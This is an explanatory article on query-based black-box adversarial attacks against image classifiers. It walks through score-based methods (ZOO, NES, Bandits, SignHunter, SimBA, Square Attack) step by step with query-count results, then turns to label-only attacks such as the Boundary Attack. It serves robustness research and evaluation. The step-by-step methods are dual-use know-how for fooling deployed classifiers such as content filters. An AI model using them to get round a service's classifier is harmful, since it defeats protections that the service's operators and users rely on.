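# Query-based black-box adversarial attacks: how well they work and whether training against them improves robustness

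## What a query-based attack is and how its success is measured

A query-based black-box attack uses trial and error to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The attacker starts with an input that the model classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a cat, sends the model many slightly altered copies, and uses each answer to choose the next alteration. The attacker needs only the access that any customer of an online image-recognition service has, and does not need to see the model's code, parameters or training data.

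An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err, even though the correct answer should stay the same. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004 and the first effective methods against neural networks to 2013. The 2013 methods needed full access to the model. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) traces the surge of work on query attacks to a 2017 method that used only the model's outputs and outperformed attacks built on a stand-in model. Most measurements since then, and the standard definitions, come from work on image classifiers.

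### Classifiers, adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An image classifier is a function f. Its input x is a list of numbers from 0 to 1, one for each colour value of each pixel, so a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 of them. The classifier outputs a score f_k(x) for every class k and predicts the class with the highest score. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most large tests, has 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, has ten.

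Let x be an image that the classifier correctly labels y. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) defines an altered input x′ as an adversarial example if the classifier's top class for x′ is no longer y, x′ lies within a distance ε of x, and x′ is still a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. The number ε is called the perturbation budget, and the changes it permits depend on the distance measure.

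The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Image files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of ε = 4/255 lets every value in the image change by up to 4 at the same time. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 116 to 124. A budget of ε = 0.05, common in papers on query attacks, allows changes of up to 12.75, about three times as much, so success rates at the two budgets are not comparable.

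The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so all the changes to an image share one budget. With an L2 budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the attacker could change one value by half its full range and leave the rest alone, or change every value by a little over 2/255 of that range.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, fixes the L∞ budget at 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and the L2 budget at 0.5 for CIFAR-10. These limits come from earlier work, which set them low enough that the true label should not change. Attack papers have often used conditions that are easier for the attacker. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) complain in *RobustBlack* that black-box attacks still owe their reputations to tests with large budgets, small models and undefended targets.

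The alteration should not change the correct label, but the formal definition holds that label fixed at y without any human check. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, note that evaluations assume the altered image keeps its label. That assumption is easy to accept for a pixel shift of four steps in 255, but it needs evidence for larger shifts and for text.

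An untargeted attack succeeds when the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the model predicts a particular class that the attacker chose beforehand. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 classes and a targeted attack with only one, so targeted attacks are harder and usually need far more queries.

### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the model itself and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each input value would affect the model's error. NIST justifies testing against such an attacker as a check on the worst case.

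A transfer attacker has no access to the target's internals but has another model for the same task, called a surrogate. The attacker uses white-box methods to build an adversarial example on the surrogate, then tries it on the target, hoping that it makes the same mistake. The attack needs no further queries to the target. Many papers call both transfer and query attacks "black-box", and some attacks combine the two by using a surrogate to help choose which queries to send.

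A query-based attacker learns from the target's outputs, and services differ in how much information they return. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes two commercial examples. Clarifai sold a detector for indecent images that returned a probability for any picture, and since there were only two classes, this gave the customer the complete set of scores. Google's Cloud Vision service chose among several thousand labels but returned scores only for the top few, at most ten. In the most restrictive case, the attacker sees only a label. Suya and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition check that returns only "match" or "no match". Attacks that use scores are score-based, and those that use only the label are label-only, though many papers call them "decision-based" or "hard-label".

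Ilyas and colleagues tested how targeted attacks performed as the attacker saw less of the model's output, using ε = 0.05 on Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier. With all the scores, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top class and its score, success fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624. With only the top label, the attack succeeded on 90% of a smaller sample of 100 images, but the median was 2.7 million queries. Attacks have come to need far fewer queries since 2018, but label-only attacks still need more than score-based ones. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports dozens of queries for the strongest score-based attacks and thousands for label-only attacks.

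### The margin loss

A score-based attacker needs a single number that tells whether an alteration helped. The usual choice is the margin loss:

L(x) = f_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x)

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among all the other classes. A negative margin means that another class scores higher than the correct one. Since the classifier predicts the class with the highest score, its prediction is wrong exactly when the margin is negative.

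Fu and colleagues describe the search that most score-based attacks share. The attacker generates a candidate inside the perturbation budget, queries the model, and keeps the candidate only if its margin is the lowest so far. The search stops when the margin turns negative or the queries run out. The scores below are invented for a three-class classifier and a photograph of a cat.

| Input | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin loss | Attacker's response |
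|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | Starts the search |
| First alteration | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25 | Keeps it |
| Second alteration | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 | Discards it |
| Third alteration | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08 | Stops: success |

The highest-scoring wrong class changed from dog to fox along the way, which does not matter in an untargeted attack. An attacker who wanted the answer "dog" would instead minimise the highest other score minus the dog score. For the third alteration that is 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36, which is still positive, so the targeted attack has failed even though the classifier is now wrong. A label-only attacker would have seen "cat", "cat", "cat", "fox" and could not have told that the first alteration helped and the second set the attack back. That missing information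 accounts for much of the difference in how many queries label-only and score-based attacks need.

Some papers, such as *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), reverse the subtraction, so a positive value means success. Cross-entropy, another common loss, depends only on the probability of the correct class, so its value doesn't always show whether the attack succeeded. Croce and Hein (2020) make this point in favour of the margin in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Suppose the correct class is "cat" and the model gives it a probability of 0.40. The model is wrong if "fox" has 0.48 and right if "dog" and "fox" have 0.30 each, but cross-entropy is the same in both cases.

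### Counting successes and queries

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example within its budgets. For untargeted attacks, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) computes it only over inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, since the model already gets the others wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

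Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 60 of those 80. The attack's success rate is 75%, and the model's robust accuracy is 20%. The 20 images that the model misclassified before the attack lower its robust accuracy but are not counted in the success rate. As Djilani and colleagues point out, the two figures add up to 100% only if the model classifies every unmodified image correctly.

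True robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation the budget allows. Croce and colleagues note that calculating it exactly is intractable in general, even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. A better attack may succeed on some of those inputs, so the measured figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

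Croce and Hein combined white-box attacks and one query attack into a fixed set called AutoAttack, which has since become a standard test. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. A high robust accuracy may therefore be due to a weak attack rather than a robust model.

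Averages over a test set can also hide how attacks complement each other. Two attacks that each break 50 of 100 images might break the same 50, in which case the model's robust accuracy against an attacker who tries both is 50%, or they might break different halves, in which case it is zero. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends comparing attacks example by example.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) defines the query budget as the maximum number of queries the attacker can make. Andriushchenko and colleagues give each attack 10,000 queries per image and describe that as standard. The count should cover every call to the model, including those used to prepare a candidate, since Fu and colleagues warn that one step of a search may take several queries.

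Benchmarks such as *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) report the success rate together with the mean and median number of queries. The mean is the total number of queries divided by the number of images, so it is the better guide to the total, but a few images that need many queries can raise it considerably. The median is the number of queries used for the middle image, so it better describes a typical image. In one of the tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, the mean was 31 and the median was 1, because the attack succeeded on the first query for at least half of the images but took many more for a minority.

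Both figures are misleading when they cover only successful attacks, as is common. If an attack fails on hard images, the average leaves out the cases that used the most queries. Zheng and colleagues found that, across many different attacks, inputs far from the decision boundary (the line where the predicted label changes) require more queries, so the missing cases are not a random sample.

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared their method, Square Attack, with an earlier one, SimBA, on Inception v3 under an L2 budget of 5. SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, which makes SimBA look much more efficient. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images where all the compared attacks succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

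That correction makes the comparison fair on the easier images but leaves out the hard ones. Counting every failure as the full 10,000 queries is a cruder way to include them, and gives about 3,970 queries per image for SimBA and 1,730 for Square Attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* uses a better method, which is to plot the success rate against the number of queries. Failed attacks stay in the denominator at every point, and a reader can look up the success rate for however many queries a real attacker could make.

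### PGD and adversarial training

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used both to test and to train networks. PGD computes the gradient of the loss for the current image, moves the input values a small step in the direction that increases the loss, brings any value outside the perturbation budget back within it, and repeats. One gradient computation gives a direction for all 268,203 values of an image at once, whereas a query attacker has to estimate or guess those directions from the model's outputs.

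PGD fails under gradient masking, when a model's gradients vanish or are misleading even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Croce and Hein show that PGD was ineffective against a CIFAR-10 model because the gradient was zero for almost every input value. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant made the attack work again without changing any predictions. Query attacks that never estimate a gradient can expose some such weaknesses, which is one reason AutoAttack includes such an attack.

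In adversarial training, the developer runs an attack, usually PGD, against the current model at each training step, then updates the model on the altered images paired with their original correct labels. NIST counts this among the few defences that have held up against strong attacks, though with longer training and usually some loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Three questions about query attacks remain. The first is how often they succeed and how many queries they need, both in the laboratory and against services that charge for queries, limit them or monitor them for attacks. The second is whether the altered inputs still mean the same thing to a person, since a success rate means little if the model's "error" is a reasonable reading of the changed input. The third is whether training a model on the examples that query attacks find makes it harder to fool in general, or only harder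 to fool with the same search method, while PGD can still find adversarial examples nearby.

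## Attacks that read confidence scores

A score-based attacker can compute the margin loss of any image by querying the model, but cannot see the gradient. Early attacks estimated the gradient from small differences in the scores and then followed it, much as PGD does. Later attacks used rougher estimates, and the most efficient ones do not estimate a gradient at all. Between 2017 and 2020, the number of queries needed for an untargeted attack on Inception v3 fell from hundreds of thousands per image to an average of about 200.

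### Measuring the gradient one value at a time

The gradient has one entry for each value in the image. An attacker can measure an entry by querying the model twice, once with that value raised by a tiny amount h and once with it lowered by h, and comparing the losses.

g_i ≈ [L(x + h·e_i) − L(x − h·e_i)] / 2h

Here e_i is an array with a 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else. Suppose h is 0.0001, and raising one pixel's red value by h gives a margin loss of 0.50002, while lowering it by h gives 0.49998. The slope is 0.00004 / 0.0002 = 0.2, which is positive, so lowering that red value brings the model closer to an error.

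Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used this formula to build an attack and worked out how many queries it needs. A 299 by 299 colour image has 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, two for each value. At 20 milliseconds per query, that is about three hours, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. Only increasing each value, and comparing each result with a single query of the unaltered image, still takes 268,204 queries.

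ZOO (short for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only a function's values) never computes the full gradient. In each round, it picks 128 pixel values at random, uses 256 queries to estimate how the attack's loss changes with each one, and updates them all at once. For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues reduced the search space by optimising a pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, which has only 3,072 values, and enlarging it to cover the image. They also used the logarithms of the model's probabilities, because a well-trained classifier often gives one class nearly all the probability, which makes small changes in the others hard to detect.

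In a test on 150 ImageNet photographs, ZOO's untargeted attack fooled Inception v3 88.9% of the time within 1,500 rounds, or up to 384,000 queries per image. Its changes had an average L2 size of 1.20, against 0.37 for the white-box attack it imitated. ZOO was designed to keep the change small while lowering the loss, but it had no fixed perturbation budget, so its success rate is not directly comparable with those of the later attacks in this section.

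In a targeted attack, Chen and colleagues tried to make the model classify a photograph of a bagel as a "grand piano", a class to which it initially gave a probability of 0.0006%. The untargeted attack had failed on the same photograph. The targeted attack succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, by starting with the coarse pattern and refining it in two stages. It failed without the refinement.

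### Random directions: the NES estimate

An attacker can succeed with only a rough estimate of the gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave a one-step attack the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the coordinates and random signs for the rest. With ε = 0.05, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. About half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were correct, only slightly more than the 50% expected from guessing.

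Natural evolution strategies (NES) can produce such a rough gradient with relatively few queries. Ilyas and colleagues used it in the 2018 targeted attacks described in the previous section. NES changes every value of the image at once, in a random direction, and estimates the gradient from the resulting change in the loss.

The derivation starts by replacing the loss L(x) with its average over noisy copies of the image:

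J(x) = E[L(x + σu)]

The direction u contains one independent draw from a standard normal distribution for each value, and σ is a small number that sets the strength of the noise. Write θ = x + σu for a noisy copy and π(θ) for its probability density, which is a normal distribution centred on x. Moving x shifts this density but does not change the function L, so the gradient with respect to x acts only on π:

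∇J(x) = ∫ L(θ) ∇π(θ) dθ

The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇π = π ∇log π, which turns the integral back into an average:

∇J(x) = E[L(θ) ∇log π(θ)]

For a normal distribution, ∇log π(θ) equals (θ − x)/σ², which is u/σ. Therefore

∇J(x) = (1/σ) E[L(x + σu) · u]

The right-hand side contains only losses, which the attacker can get from queries, and directions the attacker chose. Averaging over a finite number of random directions gives an estimate of the gradient.

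That estimate is noisy, because L(x + σu) consists mostly of the loss of the unaltered image, which has nothing to do with the direction. Ilyas and colleagues cancel this part by using every direction together with its opposite. With m pairs, the estimate is

g = (1 / 2mσ) × Σ [L(x + σu_j) − L(x − σu_j)] · u_j

For small σ, the difference in brackets is about 2σ times the slope of the loss along u_j, so each pair contributes u_j multiplied by that slope.

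For example, suppose an image has only two values, the true gradient is (3, −1), and the two directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The slope along the first direction is 3 − 1 = 2, which contributes 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2). The slope along the second is 3 + 1 = 4, which contributes 4 × (1, −1) = (4, −4). The average of these contributions is (3, −1), the true gradient. With real images, there are far fewer directions than values, so the average is only a rough estimate of the gradient.

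The attacker then uses g in place of the true gradient in PGD. If L is a loss that the attacker wants to lower, each step is

x ← clip(x − η · sign(g))

where η is the step size and "clip" brings every value back within ε of the original. Ilyas and colleagues spent 50 queries on each gradient, in 25 pairs, with σ = 0.001 and η = 0.01. With all the scores visible, the median attack took about 230 steps.

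A gradient estimate built from 25 random directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about √(25/268,203), or 0.01. Each step therefore makes little progress, and the attack needs hundreds of them. Ilyas and colleagues nevertheless report that it uses two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks, including ZOO. They did not compare it with ZOO directly, because ZOO measures its changes in the L2 norm and their attack uses L∞.

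### Bandits, SignHunter and SimBA

*Prior Convictions* proves that, when there are far fewer queries than values in the image, NES is nearly equivalent to least squares, the best possible estimator if nothing is known about the gradient beforehand. Any large improvement therefore had to come from prior knowledge, and Ilyas and colleagues found two useful kinds. Gradients at successive steps of an attack are very similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so an attacker can start from the previous estimate. Gradients at neighbouring pixels are also similar, so the attacker can treat each k × k tile of pixels as one, which reduces the number of unknowns by a factor of k².

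The Bandits attack keeps a running estimate of the gradient. Each round uses two queries to test small random changes to that estimate, then updates the estimate and uses it to alter the image. On Inception v3, with a limit of 10,000 queries, Bandits failed on 4.6% of images under the L∞ budget, compared with 22.2% for NES. On the images where NES succeeded, Bandits averaged 703 queries and NES 1,735. Reusing earlier gradient estimates lowered the failure rate to 11.6%, and adding tiling, which gives neighboring pixels the same gradient estimate, lowered it to 4.6%.

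Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, noted that PGD under an L∞ budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so measuring the entry's size wastes queries. Their attack, SignHunter, guesses a sign for every input value and moves each value by the full ε in that direction. It then tries flipping all the signs, then the first half, the second half, each quarter, and so on down to single values. It keeps each flip if the result is at least as good for the attacker.

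SignHunter works well when many gradient entries have similar magnitudes. Suppose all the magnitudes are equal and the starting guess of the signs is right for one half of the image and wrong for the other. SignHunter then finds all 268,203 signs in three queries, while flipping them one by one would take 268,204. In the worst case it needs roughly two queries per entry to match a white-box attack that takes a single full gradient step, but it usually succeeds long before that. On a classifier of handwritten digits, it fooled the model on every image with 12 queries on average, although at a large ε of 0.3. It also has no settings to tune, so an attacker doesn't need extra queries for tuning.

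SignHunter is weaker under an L2 budget because it must change every pixel value by the same amount. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly give the example of a 28 × 28 digit image with an L2 budget of 3, where SignHunter can change each pixel by only 3/28, or about 0.1. NES could instead concentrate the change on a few important pixels.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, an attack that doesn't estimate the sizes or signs of gradient components. SimBA picks a random direction from a fixed set and adds a small step in that direction to the input. If the probability of the correct class falls, it keeps the step. Otherwise it tries subtracting the step, and if that doesn't lower the probability either, it moves on to another direction. Each update takes between 1.4 and 1.5 queries on average, and the attack fits in fewer than 20 lines of code.

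The choice of directions strongly affects how well the attack works. When each direction was a single colour value of one pixel, either adding or subtracting it helped 73% of the time. With smooth, wave-like patterns across the image, this rose to 98%, and the median number of queries for an untargeted attack fell from 944 to 582. But smooth patterns cannot produce every useful change. In targeted attacks, they failed on about 2.5% of images even after 60,000 queries, while the single-pixel version succeeded on every image.

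SimBA's directions are at right angles to each other, so T accepted steps of size s give a total L2 change of s√T. This makes the size of the change easy to predict, but no later step can cancel a poor one. At the SimBA paper's step size of 0.2, 625 accepted steps use up an L2 budget of 5. In their comparison, Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that SimBA's success rate stopped rising once its changes reached the limit, which explains its many failures on Inception v3.

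### Square Attack, step by step

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2019 and compared with these methods, also uses trial and error. Each trial changes a whole square of pixels by the largest amount allowed, and later trials can overwrite earlier ones. The L∞ version works as follows.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each of the three colours up or down by the full ε, choosing at random.
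2. Query the model and compute the margin loss. If it is negative, stop.
3. Look up the current side length for the square, which shrinks on a fixed schedule.
4. Choose a random position for the square. For each colour, choose at random whether to add or subtract 2ε throughout the square.
5. Clip every value so that it stays within ε of the original and between 0 and 1.
6. Query the model. If the margin loss is lower than the best so far, keep the new image; otherwise return to the previous one.
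7. Repeat from step 3 until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

Adding 2ε and then clipping gives the whole square the same shift from the original image, whatever its pixels' previous shifts. For example, suppose ε is 0.05, or 12.75 out of 255, and the stripes have moved two neighbouring pixels with an original red value of 120 to 107.25 and 132.75. Adding 25.5 brings the first to the upper limit of 132.75 and the second to 158.25, which clipping reduces to the same limit.

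The schedule starts with squares that cover 5% of the image and halves this share eight times over 10,000 iterations. For an image 299 pixels wide, the side lengths are:

| From iteration | Share of the image | Side of the square in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 67 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 47 |
| 50 | 1.25% | 33 |
| 200 | 0.63% | 24 |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 17 |
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 12 |
| 4,000 | 0.08% | 8 |
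| 6,000 | 0.04% | 6 |
| 8,000 | 0.02% | 4 |

Large squares can lower the loss a lot at first, but later they are likely to undo useful changes, so smaller squares work better. The attack's only setting is the share of the image that the squares cover at the start, and its exact value matters little. On ResNet-50, another standard ImageNet classifier, Andriushchenko and colleagues varied it from 1.25% to 40%, and the attack always succeeded, with an average below 140 queries at every value.

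### Why the changes sit at the corners, and why squares work

The changes allowed under an L∞ budget form a box with one dimension for every image value. At a corner of the box, every value has moved by exactly +ε or −ε. If the loss were a linear function of the image, with slope g_i for value i, a change δ would alter it by the sum of g_i × δ_i. The attacker would minimize this sum by setting δ_i to −ε where the slope is positive and +ε where it is negative, which puts the change at a corner. Real networks are not linear, but Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful changes still usually lie at or near a corner. Staying at the corners leaves the attacker two options per value and uses nearly the whole budget from the first query.

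There are still 2 to the power of 268,203 corners, so the attack needs a good way to move between them. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain the choice of squares by the structure of convolutional networks, such as Inception v3 and ResNet-50. The first layer of such a network slides small square grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds the results. A change can affect this sum most if it covers every pixel under the filter.

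Among patches with the same number of pixels, a square has the most positions where a filter fits completely inside. For example, with 36 pixels, a 3 by 3 filter fits in 4 × 4 = 16 positions in a 6 by 6 square, 14 in a 4 by 9 rectangle, and 10 in a 3 by 12 strip. If the 36 pixels are scattered across the image, the filter will probably never cover nine of them at once.

Changing all the pixels in the square in the same direction within each colour channel also helps, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, as the work on Bandits had shown. If the gradient is constant across a square with side h, the combined effect of equal changes is proportional to h². If each pixel's change has a random sign instead, most of the effects cancel and the total is typically proportional to h, which makes it about 50 times smaller for a square 50 pixels wide.

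These arguments make the design plausible but don't prove that it is best. The filter argument gives only an upper limit on the change in the first layer, and the actual change depends on weights that the attacker cannot see. Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that this kind of random search approaches a point where the gradient is zero. However, the proof assumes a smooth loss and no perturbation limit, and it applies to a variant that draws a separate sign for every pixel. It does not cover the version they recommend, which needs fewer than half as many queries as that variant.

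Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that changed one design choice at a time, using 1,000 ImageNet images, a normally trained ResNet-50 and ε = 0.05. Every version of the attack succeeded on all the images, so the query counts are directly comparable.

| Shape of each change | Signs within the shape | Starting pattern | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Random for each pixel | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
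| Scattered pixels | Same within each colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Random for each pixel | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | Same within each colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | Same within each colour | Random for each pixel | 91 | 26 |
| Square | Same within each colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Gathering the changed pixels into a block saves the most queries. With one sign per colour, moving from scattered pixels to squares cuts the mean from 339 to 73. The exact shape matters less, since rectangles of random proportions average 93. The stripes mainly help with easy images, which is why they more than halve the median but reduce the mean by only a fifth. Even the crudest version, with scattered pixels and random signs, averages 401 queries, fewer than the 727 that Bandits needs on the same network. Much of the advantage over gradient estimation therefore comes from trying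 corners and keeping the ones that help.

### Results on undefended ImageNet models

The main comparison used 1,000 ImageNet images, untargeted attacks, ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The third network, VGG-16, is an older and simpler design. The means and medians include only successful attacks.

| Model | Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
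| Inception v3 | Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 218 |
| Inception v3 | SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | Bandits | 1.4% | 727 | 136 |
| ResNet-50 | SignHunter | 0.1% | 129 | 39 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | Bandits | 2.0% | 394 | 36 |
| VGG-16 | SignHunter | 0.3% | 95 | 43 |
| VGG-16 | Square Attack | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

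The random stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the images. The Bandits figures are better than those its inventors reported because Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed a bug in the code that selected the test images. Square Attack has the fewest failures, so its lead is larger than the table shows. Its random choices had little effect on the number of queries. Over ten repeats on ResNet-50, the mean was 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2.

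The perturbation budget matters much more. The changes are visible at ε = 0.05 but imperceptible at 4/255, the limit RobustBench uses. When Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the test at 4/255, Square Attack still failed on only 0.3% of images against ResNet-50, but the mean number of queries rose from 73 to 652 and the median from 11 to 213. Against Inception v3, failures rose from 0.3% to 5.4% and the mean rose to 1,013 queries. An attacker who wants to hide the changes from people can therefore expect to need hundreds of queries per image rather than dozens.

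Targeted attacks need many queries even at the larger budget. On Inception v3, with a limit of 100,000 queries, Square Attack reached the chosen class for every image, with a mean of 4,584 queries and a median of 2,859. SignHunter averaged 8,814 queries and failed on 1.1% of images, while Bandits averaged 25,341 and failed on 7.5%. Djilani and colleagues warn that random search may be inefficient for targeted attacks compared with methods that follow a gradient. These results do not support that warning under an L∞ budget, although the L2 results give it some support.

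### Weaker results under an L2 budget

Because an L2 budget limits the total change to an image rather than the change to each value, the L2 version of Square Attack picks two square windows at random, erases the existing change in one, and uses the freed budget for a stronger change in the other. Each new change has two peaks with opposite signs and fades towards the window's edges.

With an L2 budget of 5, Square Attack failed on 0.7% of images for ResNet-50 and averaged 616 queries, more than eight times as many as under the L∞ budget. It still failed less often than Bandits (6.8%) and SimBA (12.7%). On Inception v3, its failure rate was 7.1%, compared with 0.3% under L∞.

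Part of this gap comes from the difference in budgets. If all 268,203 values change by 0.05, the L2 norm of the change is 0.05 × √268,203, or about 26. The L∞ test therefore allowed changes about five times as large in L2 norm as the L2 test did.

But the smaller budget does not explain the targeted results, because all the attacks had the same L2 limit in those tests. With up to 60,000 queries per image on Inception v3, Square Attack failed on 33.5% of 200 images, compared with 24.5% for Bandits and 25.5% for SimBA. When the attacker must cause one particular misclassification and can change each pixel only slightly, a gradient estimate or a series of small steps seems to work better than large random squares.

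### How newer attacks compare

These ImageNet figures all date from 2020 or earlier and come from models with no defence against adversarial examples. Adversarial training makes Square Attack fail much more often. Network design also affects how easily a model is fooled, even without adversarial training. Zheng and colleagues benchmarked 29 query attacks and found ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, two more recent networks, harder to fool than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches instead of sliding filters across it, so the argument for squares does not directly apply. Square Attack does work on three less common convolutional networks whose filters skip pixels, fooling each of them on every image with an average of 48 to 86 queries.

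The same benchmark, which covers methods published up to 2023, ranks Square Attack first among random-search attacks and SignHunter first among those that estimate gradients. MCG was the best score-based attack overall, but it also uses a surrogate model, so its advantage depends on the attacker having a suitable stand-in for the target.

Research in 2025 often kept Square Attack's basic idea and changed one part of it. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) describes a search that also builds its changes from squares but improves ten candidates together instead of one. The paper's baseline is Square Attack's 2020 results on ImageNet, including the 0.3% failure rate and 197 queries on Inception v3. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) replaces the squares with regions that follow the content of the image.

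*Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compares a more general method, GS-PowerHP, with Square Attack on 100 images from each of three datasets. Square Attack succeeded on every image. GS-PowerHP matched it on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with much smaller changes. On ImageNet its changes were also smaller, but it succeeded less often. Comparing the size of the changes puts Square Attack at a disadvantage, because it makes changes almost as large as allowed from the start and stops at the first success without trying to shrink them. A smaller change helps an attacker who wants to avoid notice, but not one who only has to stay within a fixed limit.

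In July 2026, *Random Logit Scaling* still described Square Attack as very powerful and query-efficient. It named BruSLe, a 2024 method, as the state of the art among attacks that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. BruSLe learns from earlier queries which pixels are worth changing. Its query counts cannot be compared with those for ε = 0.05 because its budget limits only how many pixels change.

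## Attacks that see only the predicted label

A label-only attacker cannot see the small score improvements that guide a score-based search. The label usually changes only when an input crosses the decision boundary, so the attacker has to search only the narrow region around that boundary, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains. Elsewhere, most queries return the same label and don't help the attacker choose a direction.

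Most label-only attacks therefore start across the decision boundary, with an image that the model already labels differently, such as random noise or a photograph of a dog. The attacker moves this image as close as possible to the original photograph of a cat while keeping the label different. Since "dog" is the right label for the starting photograph, the image becomes an adversarial example only if it gets within the perturbation budget ε of the cat photograph and the model still does not label it "cat".

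The approach is older than the research on fooling neural networks. *SurFree* (2020) traces its main ingredients, including the binary search for the boundary and the gradient estimate at that boundary, to research that began in 1997 on removing watermarks from images.

### Making a score out of labels

In the targeted tests by Ilyas and colleagues described earlier, the median number of queries rose about 4-fold when the attacker saw only the top score, and a further 54-fold when the attacker saw only the predicted label.

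The version that sees the top score starts from a photograph of the target class. It alternates between pulling the image towards the original, as far as it can without losing the target label, and raising the target's score with the NES gradient estimate. The label-only version does the same with a substitute for the missing score. Ilyas and colleagues reasoned that an image deep inside the target class's region should keep its label when the attacker adds random noise, while an image near the edge should often lose it. Their proxy score is the share of noisy copies that keep the target label:

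S(x) = (1/n) × Σ R(x + μδ_j)

Each δ_j is random noise with values between −1 and 1, μ sets its strength, and R is 1 if the model returns the target label and 0 if it doesn't. If the service returns a ranked list of labels, R can also increase as the target label moves up the list.

For example, suppose 20 of 50 noisy copies keep the target label, which gives a score of 0.40. After a small step, 23 of 50 keep it, and the score is 0.46. The step may have helped, but chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.07, so the attacker needs many copies to be sure. If a gradient estimate needs 50 scores and each score needs 50 copies, one step takes 2,500 queries.

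### Boundary Attack: a random walk

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use the model's scores. It is a random walk along the decision boundary. Each step moves the image in a random direction while keeping its distance from the original the same, then moves it slightly towards the original. If the label is still wrong, the attack keeps the new image. Otherwise it returns to the previous one. Discarding failed random changes in this way is known as rejection sampling.

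The sideways moves are essential because an image that moved only straight towards the original would stop at the first point where the label changed back. Sideways moves let the image follow the boundary to places closer to the original.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it goes. Over a short distance the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of sideways moves should still produce the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local curve of the boundary, and the attack shortens them. It also shortens its steps towards the original when they fail too often. The walk has converged when the steps towards the original approach zero length.

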